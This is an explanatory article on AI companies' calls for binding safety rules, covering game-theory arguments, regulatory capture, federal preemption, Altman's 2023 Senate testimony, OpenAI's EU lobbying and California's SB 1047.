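# Level-playing-field appeals in AI companies' calls for safety regulation

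## The argument for rules that bind every developer, and how to test its sincerity

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 several of them have asked governments for binding safety rules. They usually argue that testing and safeguards take money and time, so a company that takes care will lose business to one that does not, unless the law requires both to do so. A public request for a rule that binds every competitor is a level-playing-field appeal. Frontier developers have also opposed particular safety bills, bargained for weaker ones and asked Congress to override state laws, which raises the question of what outsiders can infer when a firm asks to be regulated.

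A request for rules that bind every developer is, by itself, weak evidence of a firm's motive, because a firm that fears an accident and a firm that wants to burden a competitor could publish the same statement. To tell them apart, one needs to know how each motive would lead a firm to make the request and what else it would lead the firm to do.

### Early statements of the argument

Before the bills existed, OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, a statement of operating principles, that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work) might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to the goal first, it would stop competing and help, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. This remedy did not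 involve government. OpenAI also wrote that it had to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough. The Charter therefore allowed OpenAI to keep competing until another project met its condition.

This was a voluntary commitment, a safety promise that a company makes publicly and can withdraw without legal penalty. OpenAI later cited the clause, along with a cap on its shareholders' returns, in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. Such structures can change. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's mission statement in a tax filing released in November 2025 no longer contained the word "safely", which had appeared in every earlier filing. The omission is weak evidence about what the company does in practice, but it illustrates why a rival, or the public, might not want to rely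 on a company's own documents.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then at OpenAI, explained the worry in economic terms. In most industries, customers, liability law and regulation push companies to spend on safety. The researchers thought all three were weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how risky a complex model is, and many of the people a failure would hurt never bought the product. A court can't collect more than a company owns, so a company may give too little weight to a catastrophe. Competition makes these problems worse. When one firm cuts safety work to move faster, its rivals fall behind and cut theirs too, and everyone ends up in roughly the same position with a riskier product.

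This doesn't happen with medicines, even though being early to market is also worth a great deal there. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have already made drug companies bear more of the cost of failure. Drug companies still race to market, but safety doesn't fall as far.

They acknowledged that their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to moving first, and they cited research suggesting that later entrants often do better. They warned that badly designed regulation can discourage innovation and even increase risk, and that AI companies can move abroad. Most of the remedies they proposed were forms of cooperation, such as joint research and more openness. But their examples of industry self-regulation suggest some role for the state. They noted that observers generally rate the nuclear industry's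 inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, above the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, and that the difference may be due to the institute's agreement with a federal regulator that can impose real sanctions.

The appeal also extended beyond general-purpose AI. Askell and colleagues pointed to Microsoft, which in 2018 called for rules obliging companies to reduce the risks of facial recognition. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2025 when it endorsed California's SB 53. Some people outside the companies accept the premise. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) (2025), a Washington think tank, judged that voluntary information-sharing by AI laboratories would probably not be enough as the drawbacks of transparency grew. CNAS (2026) later recommended mandatory disclosure of certain severe risks to government, and clearer liability.

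### Why a careful firm might need a rule

In an invented example, two firms each have sales of 50, and a safety programme costs 10. A firm that skips the programme ships sooner and takes 15 in sales from a rival that runs it. Each firm that skips the programme also adds 8 to both firms' expected accident losses, because an accident at one would frighten the customers of both.

If both are careful, each earns 50 − 10 = 40. If only one is careless, it earns 50 + 15 − 8 = 57, while the careful one earns 50 − 15 − 10 − 8 = 17. If both are careless, the lost sales cancel out and each earns 50 − 16 = 34.

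| | Firm B careful | Firm B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A careful** | A 40, B 40 | A 17, B 57 |
| **Firm A careless** | A 57, B 17 | A 34, B 34 |

If Firm A expects Firm B to be careful, skipping precautions raises A's profit from 40 to 57. If A expects B to be careless, skipping them raises A's profit from 17 to 34. A gains 17 either way, so it skips them whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so each firm earns 34 when both could have earned 40 by being careful.

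Askell and colleagues write the condition for taking care as *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*. Here *p* is the probability that the other firm takes care, *a* and *b* are a careful firm's payoffs against a careful and a careless rival, and *c* and *d* are a careless firm's payoffs against the same two rivals. With the numbers above, the left side is 17 less than the right for every value of *p*. Greater trust, one of the five factors that they say help cooperation, therefore doesn't change the result unless the payoffs change too.

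An expected penalty above 17 leads both firms to run the programme. At 18, skipping it against a careful rival yields 39, which is less than the 40 from running it, and skipping it against a careless rival yields 16, which is less than 17. A firm will multiply the fine by its chance of getting caught, so if the regulator catches one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 68. If nobody investigates violations, even a large fine doesn't change the payoffs in the table.

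The gain of 17 from skipping the programme is the 10 the firm saves plus the 15 of sales it captures, minus the 8 of added accident risk it bears. Without the captured sales, the gain falls to 2. So in this example competition accounts for most of the temptation, as the companies claim. But a small temptation remains without competition, because each firm ignores the 8 it inflicts on the other. The table also leaves out harm to people outside both firms, so a penalty just big enough to restore the firms' joint profit may be too small to protect the public.

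The firms seem to have more reason to cooperate when they play the game repeatedly. A firm that stops taking care gains 17 once. If its rival then stops too, the firm loses 6 in every later round and is behind after three of them. Askell and colleagues make the general point that repeated interaction favours cooperation. Repetition only helps, however, if each firm can see what the other is doing, and safety spending inside a laboratory is hard to see.

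Askell and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn between what an actor wants to do itself and what it wants others to do. In the example, a firm skips the programme when there is no rule but still honestly prefers a rule, so it is too quick to call the firm hypocritical for not acting already. A firm that cares only about profit would also ask for the rule, since 40 is more than 34, so a level-playing-field appeal can be true without being evidence of good character.

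### The same request from another motive

In a different case, an incumbent already runs a safety programme, and a proposed rule would make such programmes compulsory. The extra paperwork would cost the incumbent 2. A smaller rival with a total profit of 8 would have to spend 10 to build a programme from nothing. The rule would turn its profit into a loss of 2, so the rival would close. The incumbent would gain from the rule if it earned more than 2 from the rival's former customers.

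When a company seeks a rule because it burdens competitors more than itself, economists call the tactic raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until a competitor gives up. They noted that predatory pricing costs the large firm money now in return for uncertain profit later, while a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. The dominant firm can gain even if its rivals stay in the market, because rivals with higher costs produce less, which lets it raise its price or its market share. Their condition for profit is that the price the dominant firm can charge, at its original output, rises by more than its average cost. One of their cases, an industry-wide wage agreement, involved no regulator but hurt small, labour-intensive firms more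 than it hurt large firms with more machinery.

The incumbent in the second example adopted the safety programme before anyone forced it to. That looks admirable, and a sincere firm would have done the same, so an outsider can't use early compliance to tell a sincere firm from a self-interested one. The design of the rule is a better clue. A bill that exempts small developers can't drive them out through compliance costs, although it could still burden a large rival that had spent less on safety.

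The Chicago economist George Stigler made the broader claim, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. He listed four favours that an industry may seek from the state: cash, control over the entry of new firms, measures against substitutes (or in support of complementary products), and price-fixing. Entry control is often better for the industry than cash, because new firms would claim a share of any subsidy. His examples included truck weight limits of the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more and therefore competed with the trains.

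People now associate Stigler's article with the phrase "regulatory capture," which means the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in their chapter on the article, point out that he never used the phrase in it. A ProMarket retrospective published fifty years after the article put overclaiming first among its weaknesses. Stigler allowed for exceptions, and some of his evidence doesn't fit the idea that the largest firms write the rules. Under the oil import program of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

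When Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, he found that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly ones. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explained this by analogy to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle, since they want fewer sellers on Sunday but not less drinking. His warning signs included lighter requirements for existing firms than for new ones, and rules that prescribe a particular technology instead of a result. His favourite case was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even those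 that burned clean coal. The requirement delighted both producers of dirty coal in the eastern states and most environmental groups.

The bootlegger and the Baptist are different people in Yandle's story, but in an AI company they may be colleagues or even the same person. Askell and colleagues treated companies as pure profit-seekers to study a bad case, but said they did not find this plausible, because people with ordinary concerns about harm run, fund and work in companies. A chief executive can believe that reckless rivals are dangerous and also notice that a rule would hurt those rivals.

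A company's self-interest in a rule doesn't make the rule bad either. The economist Sam Peltzman, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts, observed that drug-approval requirements and the 2010 bank reforms favour large firms, which can absorb the cost more easily, but that such rules may still do more good than harm for health or safety. The right response in those cases is to weigh the loss of competition against the rule's benefits. The prospect of private advantage can even encourage something useful. Puller (2006) studied whether society might be better off when firms innovate partly to subject their rivals to tougher standards. Whether a bill deserves to pass is a separate question from why a company supports it, but the company's motives still matter to legislators, who depend on companies for technical information and need to know how far to trust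 their advice on the details.

### State bills, vetoes and preemption

Much of the later record concerns how American states pass laws. A bill becomes law when the legislature passes it and the governor signs it. If the governor vetoes it, the bill dies unless legislators override the veto by a supermajority, which in California is two-thirds of each chamber. A company that dislikes a bill can therefore ask for amendments in committee, lobby against the bill before the final vote, or write to the governor once it passes.

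Even a signed state law may not last, because Congress can override it with a federal law on the same matter. This power, called preemption, rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. *Federal Preemption* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) divides it into two forms. Congress may preempt state law expressly, in the text of a statute. Courts may also find preemption implied when federal regulation leaves no room for state rules, when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose. A statute with an express clause can still preempt other state law by implication. In *Geier v. American Honda*, the Supreme Court held that the preemption clause in a car-safety statute did not itself bar certain state lawsuits, but that the statute and its regulations barred them by implication.

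Congress also chooses how much state law to displace. Floor preemption removes only weaker state laws and lets states demand more. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law group, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states set stricter pollution standards than the federal ones, as states have done. Ceiling preemption also bars states from demanding more than the federal law does. For example, Congress might require AI developers to report serious incidents within thirty days. Floor preemption would then void a state's sixty-day rule but leave a ten-day rule in force, while ceiling preemption would void both.

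Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argued that regulatory ceilings and floors differ in more than strictness. A ceiling gives companies one predictable rule, which its supporters want, but it puts every decision in one institution at one time. If that institution errs, falls under industry influence or fails to update its rule, nobody else can correct it, whereas a floor leaves other lawmakers free to act. Buzbee (2009) later noted that ceilings were also far less common than floors. The case for uniformity is still serious. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress has usually preempted state technology laws to stop conflicting rules from fragmenting a national industry, to keep outlier states from imposing their preferences on everyone, or to draw on federal expertise. It also found that Congress typically replaces the state rules it preempts with a federal one.

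The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reported in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State AI Regulation* that the United States had no significant federal AI legislation, while every state had introduced AI bills during 2025 and 38 had adopted some.

### Six tests for the later record

One way to test a firm's sincerity is to look for costly signals, which are acts that a firm with other aims would not find worthwhile. The incumbent in the second example sends no such signal when it asks for a rule that costs it 2 and removes a competitor. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) (2023) distinguished four ways in which AI signals can carry a cost. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can take on sunk costs at the outset, such as spending on testing facilities, or instalment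 costs, such as continuing verification. It can also take on reducible costs, which it may later recover, such as spending on research into more interpretable models. Reducible costs seem the weakest evidence of motive, since the same research may improve the product. CSET also cautioned that signals are noisy and that companies may count costs differently from governments.

The six tests below look for costs of this sort, or for their absence. Each can mislead.

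1. **Does the firm back bills actually on offer?** Support for regulation in general commits a company to nothing, and the bootlegger's interest lies in the details. But a refusal may reflect an honest objection to bad drafting, and an endorsement may come only once a bill is certain to pass or has lost its teeth. It helps to know when the firm spoke, and whether it proposed text that it would accept.

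2. **Does it accept costs beyond its present practice?** A firm that asks for exactly what it already does gives up little. Such a rule can still be worth having, because it stops the firm and its rivals from sliding back when competition tightens. And paying a real cost doesn't exclude a selfish motive. Yandle cites the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land to protect the spotted owl. The same policy closed more than five million acres of federal forest and drove up the price of lumber, and Weyerhaeuser's quarterly profit rose 81 percent.

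3. **Does it want enforcement against itself?** In the first example the rule worked only because the expected penalty exceeded 17. The things to look for are access for independent evaluators (outside bodies that check a developer's models or safety practices), fines large enough to matter, and pre-harm enforcement, which is the power to penalise a developer for inadequate precautions before any damage has happened. A firm may resist these because it doubts the regulator's competence. Askell and colleagues worried that regulators who cannot measure AI risk would be too strict or too lax. A firm that is sure of passing every inspection, on the other hand, finds enforcement cheap to support.

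4. **Does private lobbying match public statements?** A gap between the two is probably the most direct evidence of insincerity available. The evidence is patchy, though. Federal lobbying reports give amounts and subjects but need not say which side the lobbyist took, and a trade association may take a position that one of its members dislikes. A perfect match proves only consistency, and a company can be consistently self-serving.

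5. **Does the position survive changes in politics and business?** A promise made when regulation is popular and rivals are far behind has not cost anything yet. The informative moment comes when a new government is hostile to rules, or when a competitor catches up. Changing one's mind is not always bad faith, since new evidence about risk can justify it, so the firm's stated reasons need checking against what had changed by then. Constancy may likewise mean only that the firm's interests stayed the same.

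6. **Does it accept floor preemption?** A firm that wants strong protection should have little to fear from a state that demands more, and a firm that wants relief will prefer a ceiling, especially a low one. This is the test most open to an innocent explanation, because fifty different sets of requirements are a real burden and could consume effort better spent on safety. A large developer might also favour a floor for a bad reason: it can afford fifty sets of lawyers and a small rival can't. What the federal standard contains therefore matters as much as the kind of preemption. A firm that asks for a ceiling over a demanding federal law is making a different request from one that asks for a ceiling over almost nothing.

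## 2023: requests for licensing in Washington and lobbying in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that could license the most capable AI models and revoke the licences. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT the previous November and GPT-4, its most capable model, in March. Senator Richard Durbin told the witnesses that he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation, according to a rush transcript on Tech Policy Press (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Eight days later, in London, Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's draft AI law.

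### What Altman asked the Senate for

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman proposed three, according to the official hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). An agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. Safety standards would include specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent experts would audit whether a model met the standards, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone. When Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that a firm would behave better if the agency could put it out of business, Altman agreed that the agency should have that power.

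His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was milder. It recommended that the government "consider" a combination of licensing or registration requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities, along with incentives to comply. Registration is weaker than licensing because the government only learns that a model exists, while a licensing agency can refuse permission to build or release it.

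Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line would fall. Altman said the easiest measure was compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a line based on what a model can do, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to draw. Asked for examples, he named models that can manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and models that could help someone create new biological agents. He wanted a different framework for start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use and modify. He told Senator Peter Welch that they would still have to follow some rules, because a smaller model can also do great harm, but that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead.

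The line would also have exempted OpenAI for the time being. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing because of where the technology was heading, not what models could already do. Five weeks later, *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), his written answers to the senators, supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations" of highly capable models, meaning those likely to exceed models already shown to be safe. Under that wording, GPT-4 would probably not have needed a licence.

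Kennedy had also asked in writing for the specific tests that a model has to pass before release. Altman replied by describing how OpenAI made its decisions. A safety board reviewed models likely to have much greater or newer capabilities. OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as the share of a certain kind of request that a model should refuse, and sometimes judged more broadly whether its understanding of the risks had settled. He enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, which describes the dangers OpenAI had looked for and how it addressed them, and wrote that OpenAI and other leading laboratories were still working on standardised tests. That is a fair reason for not having a list, but it meant that OpenAI was asking the government to enforce pass marks it had not yet set for itself, and that nobody could say how much a licence would cost the company.

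### Danger or competition?

Gizmodo's report on the hearing, *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That'll Totally Work*, paraphrased Altman as suggesting that testing and licensing requirements could help create fair conditions for competition, but did not quote him saying so. No such remark appears in the transcript that Hendrix published or in the written statement. The Associated Press report, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023), doesn't mention one either, but its timestamp is three minutes before the hearing was due to start, so O'Brien was probably working from prepared remarks.

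Altman based his case for an agency on the technology's dangers. When Graham asked why he was so willing to have one, Altman replied that OpenAI had been clear about the technology's downsides as well as its benefits, and that the downsides were the reason. Earlier, he had said his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world.

Altman came closest to an economic argument in his written answers, where he wrote that if liability rules are too lax, a company may benefit from the lack of oversight "at the expense of the overall good of society". This point is about harm to outsiders, and it would hold even for a company with no competitors. He didn't argue that careless companies would take business from careful ones, which an argument about undercutting would require.

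When he talked about competition, he presented it as a reason for restraint in regulating. Welch asked him about the perils of an agency, and he said it might slow American industry so much that China or somebody else made faster progress, and might impose burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not.

The argument that safety was losing out to competition came from Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent sceptic of current AI methods, who testified beside Altman. He said OpenAI had become largely beholden to Microsoft, its biggest investor, and that the two companies' contest with Google over search had forced Google's parent, Alphabet, to rush out products and give less weight to safety. Two senators also assumed there was a race. Marcus and thousands of others had signed a letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more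 powerful than GPT-4, but Senator Cory Booker said nobody would pause because "this thing is a race". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, worried that foreign adversaries would move ahead.

Altman had his own chance to say that OpenAI couldn't slow down alone, when Senator Josh Hawley asked him about the pause. He said instead that the letter had the wrong frame. Audits and safety standards mattered more than the calendar, and he didn't know what anyone would do when the six months ran out. OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 at the time, he added, and had no plans to start within six months. (The rush transcript prints some of these answers under Hawley's name, but they are plainly Altman's.)

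In his May 2023 testimony, Altman asked for rules that would bind every leading developer, but this wasn't a level-playing-field appeal because he didn't cite careless rivals as a reason. He told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, which removes one personal motive but leaves the company's need for revenue and investors. Marcus, who sat next to him, said for the record that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious, though this was only Marcus's impression of his manner.

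### IBM, Microsoft and Anthropic

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, gave the same senators the opposite advice. IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. The law would define the uses that posed the greatest risk to people and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, companies would also have to test their systems for bias and other effects on the public, and attest that they had done so.

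Graham asked Montgomery whether the country needed an agency for AI, and she said she didn't think so. She argued that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that waiting for a new body could delay action on present harms. Asked whether developers should need a licence, she said some might. She then softened her position, agreeing with Senator Christopher Coons that the existing regulators were under-resourced and lacked many of the powers they needed, and telling Booker that she could imagine the need for a nimble monitoring agency.

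Her approach had the advantage of addressing harms that had already happened, such as discrimination in lending or hiring. Its weakness, as Hirono pointed out, was that general-purpose systems are hard to sort by use, because the same model can write a joke or produce material for election fraud. Commercial interest may have shaped both companies' positions. OpenAI's business depended on a few very capable models, while IBM sold technology to other businesses and had no consumer chatbot to defend. But IBM's proposed rules would have applied to its own customers, so its position also had drawbacks for IBM.

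Six days after the hearing, Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* on the company's website. For systems far more capable than people, they proposed an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect and audit the largest projects. They also wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to limit how fast frontier capabilities could grow each year. This second proposal is closer to an argument from competition, because companies need such an agreement only if each would otherwise go faster than it should. However, they did not say that careless firms were taking business from careful ones.

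Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* the same week, with a foreword by its president, Brad Smith. It divided the industry into layers and proposed a different kind of rule for each. Applications would mostly fall under existing law. A new agency would license highly capable models and the data centres that trained and ran them. Microsoft justified these rules mainly by the power of the technology and the need to keep it under human control. As one of the world's largest cloud companies, Microsoft could meet the requirements for a data-centre licence more easily than a newcomer could, so its proposal fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better than OpenAI's does. This doesn't show what Microsoft intended. If dangerous models can only run in large data centres, regulating those data centres makes sense whoever owns them.

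Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July. He warned that within two or three years AI systems might help many more people carry out biological attacks, based on a study Anthropic had done with biosecurity experts. He recommended protecting the supply chain for advanced chips and the models themselves from theft, testing and auditing powerful new models, and publicly funding research on measuring what models do. Like Altman, he argued that action was urgent because of the danger. None of these four companies made undercutting by rivals its main public argument in 2023. Anthropic argued that the law should stop careful firms from losing out in connection with later bills.

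### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

Europe already had a bill, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. It sorted AI systems by risk and would require providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, to document them, test them and put them under human oversight. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because their developers can't know every use in advance. During 2022, governments and members of the European Parliament discussed whether to regulate the models themselves.

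Billy Perrigo reported in TIME on 20 June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's draft AI Act. He had obtained documents from the European Commission under freedom-of-information rules, including a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to European officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not a high-risk system in itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI objected to an amendment that might have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It suggested that the Act's separate duty to label such material would be enough. OpenAI also worried that it could not make safety fixes quickly if each change to a model needed a new assessment.

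The version that the Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment that OpenAI disliked. It did put duties on the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, including duties to assess risks and to disclose copyrighted training material. The final law, which the EU adopted in 2024, has a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. Developers of such models must supply technical documentation, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (The details went into a Code of Practice that the EU finished in July 2025.)

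OpenAI thus got the classification it wanted, but its models were still subject to rules. It is hard to say how much its paper contributed. Google and Microsoft had also told EU officials that the burden should fall on companies that put general-purpose models to risky uses, and many legislators had their own doubts about treating every text generator as high-risk.

OpenAI told TIME that it had written the paper at EU policymakers' request, drawing on its experience of deploying GPT-3 safely. It said the draft had since changed, that it had spoken publicly about how the technology was advancing, and that it still supported the EU's aims. The dates partly support this explanation, since OpenAI sent the paper two months before releasing ChatGPT and eight months before Altman testified.

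There is still some tension between the two positions. OpenAI argued in Brussels, as IBM did in Washington, that risk depends on use, while Altman told Washington he wanted to license models whatever their use. The positions are compatible if OpenAI thought GPT-3 harmless enough to judge by its uses and expected later models to be dangerous in themselves. But in both places the company favoured a dividing line that would have put its current products under the lighter rules.

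Altman's remark about leaving Europe is harder to attribute to an old draft. On 24 May 2023 he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would cease operating in the EU if it could not. He objected to how the draft then defined high-risk systems and said there were technical limits to what was possible. European politicians called this a threat. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave. His original statement was conditional, and a company may sincerely want regulation but find one law impossible to obey. But he made the statement eight days after offering the Senate the power to close his company, and it concerned a law that had a good chance of passing.

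### The White House commitments

In his written answers to the Senate, Altman said companies could make voluntary commitments on testing before release, marking AI-generated content and preventing misuse while new laws took shape. A month later, on 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced such commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models internally and with outside experts before release, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to let outsiders report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, and support research on the technology's risks and benefits. Eight more companies, including IBM, joined in September.

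These were the first safety standards that the leading American developers had all accepted. Breaking them in public would be embarrassing, but the document set no penalties and assigned nobody to inspect the companies. It also left much to the companies' judgement, such as how much testing was enough. Most of the testing promises applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, as Altman's licences would have.

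Many of the commitments were also familiar practice. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 and had paid or invited outside experts to attack it. According to Altman, it had also let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, check whether the model could act autonomously. The companies said they intended the commitments to be temporary, lasting until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

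### The charge of regulatory capture

Speakers at the May hearing raised the possibility of regulatory capture. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate, and he proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus, who supported licensing, warned that a bad scheme could "keep out the little players" without changing anything else. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said that the companies would outmaneuver a new agency if it lacked money and scientific expertise. Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run the agency, and Altman offered to send him recommendations. The offer was a small example of how companies could influence their own regulator.

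In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded Google's deep-learning research group, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models and were encouraging fear of human extinction to win burdensome licensing laws. That autumn Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of lobbying to capture regulation of the industry. He argued that if they succeeded, a handful of companies would control AI. Hassabis rejected the accusation. Open-source developers objected on practical grounds that a volunteer project can't afford the documentation and audits that a large company can, and that it can't control what others do with a model after publishing it.

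The critics also had commercial interests. Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models, and Ng ran a fund that built AI start-ups. Having such interests doesn't make the critics wrong, and the same is true of Altman and OpenAI.

The firms' main reply was that licensing should apply only above a capability threshold. Altman had told the Senate that it should not stop open-source work or new companies, and OpenAI's post on superintelligence said that models below a high level of capability should need no licence or audit. If lawmakers had adopted that design, a start-up with a model below the threshold would have had no licensing or audit costs, which answers the simplest version of the charge.

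A compute threshold doesn't resolve every version of the objection. Altman said the threshold might have to come down as algorithms improved, which would bring in developers with smaller budgets. A threshold based on capabilities would also bring them in, even if nobody changed it, because a given capability gets cheaper to build each year. Nor does a threshold help a large company that publishes its models. In his written answers, Altman suggested that licence holders might have to adopt state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards. OpenAI could have done so easily, since it kept its weights private and let customers use its models through its own servers. Meta could not have met a strict version of that rule without giving up open release. Such a licence would have burdened Meta, a major rival, much more than OpenAI, though that might have been justified if publishing a dangerous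 model is riskier than renting it out.

### Applying the tests to 2023

At the end of the May hearing, Blumenthal remarked that many industries tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules", and then turn out to dislike every rule. He thought his witnesses were different. Washington provided little evidence to test that view, because no licensing bill came to a vote, although he and Hawley published a framework for one in September 2023. The main legislative test that year was the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI asked for narrower duties under it. That is some evidence against the company but not proof of bad faith, because OpenAI did not ask the EU to drop the bill and told officials which provisions it disliked and what could replace them.

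Altman went further on enforcement than he needed to. He readily accepted independent audits and an agency that could withdraw licences, which is a stronger way to enforce rules before harm occurs than a fine. He was more guarded about lawsuits. When Graham asked whether someone harmed by ChatGPT could sue, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise, though he agreed that companies should bear clear responsibility and did not claim the immunity that social media firms have for their users' posts. He later proposed dividing responsibility between developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users, with some account taken of whether a user had ignored the developer's rules. This principle is reasonable, and it would also reduce what OpenAI had to pay.

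He risked little by supporting licensing at the time. The rules would have applied to future models, they resembled what OpenAI said it already did, and Congress showed no sign of passing them soon. His offer to accept a strong regulator was therefore weak evidence that he wanted one.

The OpenAI paper is the only document from this period that lets outsiders compare what the company told officials privately with what it told the public, and it became available only because a journalist requested it from the Commission. In it, OpenAI pressed for lighter treatment of its existing products, while its chief executive called for strict treatment of future ones. The two positions are compatible, but someone who had heard only the Senate testimony would have had a misleading idea of what OpenAI wanted from legislators.

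Altman offered no view in 2023 on how a federal licence should affect state law, so it is unclear from that year's record whether OpenAI would accept floor preemption. Marcus came closest to the issue when he said that companies would not want to train different models for Missouri and California. Altman's support for licensing did not last. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

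## 2024: the fight over California's SB 1047

Congress did not vote on a licensing bill in 2023, so the first serious American test of the companies' requests came from a state. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have put legal safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The state Senate passed it 32–1 in May. Most of the industry spent the summer trying to change or stop it. The Legislature passed an amended version at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

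SB 1047 was milder than the licensing scheme Altman had described to the US Senate because developers would not have needed official approval to release a model. They would have written and published their own safety rules, and auditors and the state's attorney general would have held them to those rules.

### What the bill would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which until 2027 meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, using computing power worth more than $100 million. (The EU's threshold for systemic risk was a tenth of that compute, with no minimum cost.) A company that adapted someone else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 California's Government Operations Agency could change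 the compute thresholds, but it could adjust the dollar thresholds only for inflation. A start-up that trained its own model for $20 million would therefore have stayed outside the bill whatever the agency decided.

The duties concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of similar gravity. A developer wasn't responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

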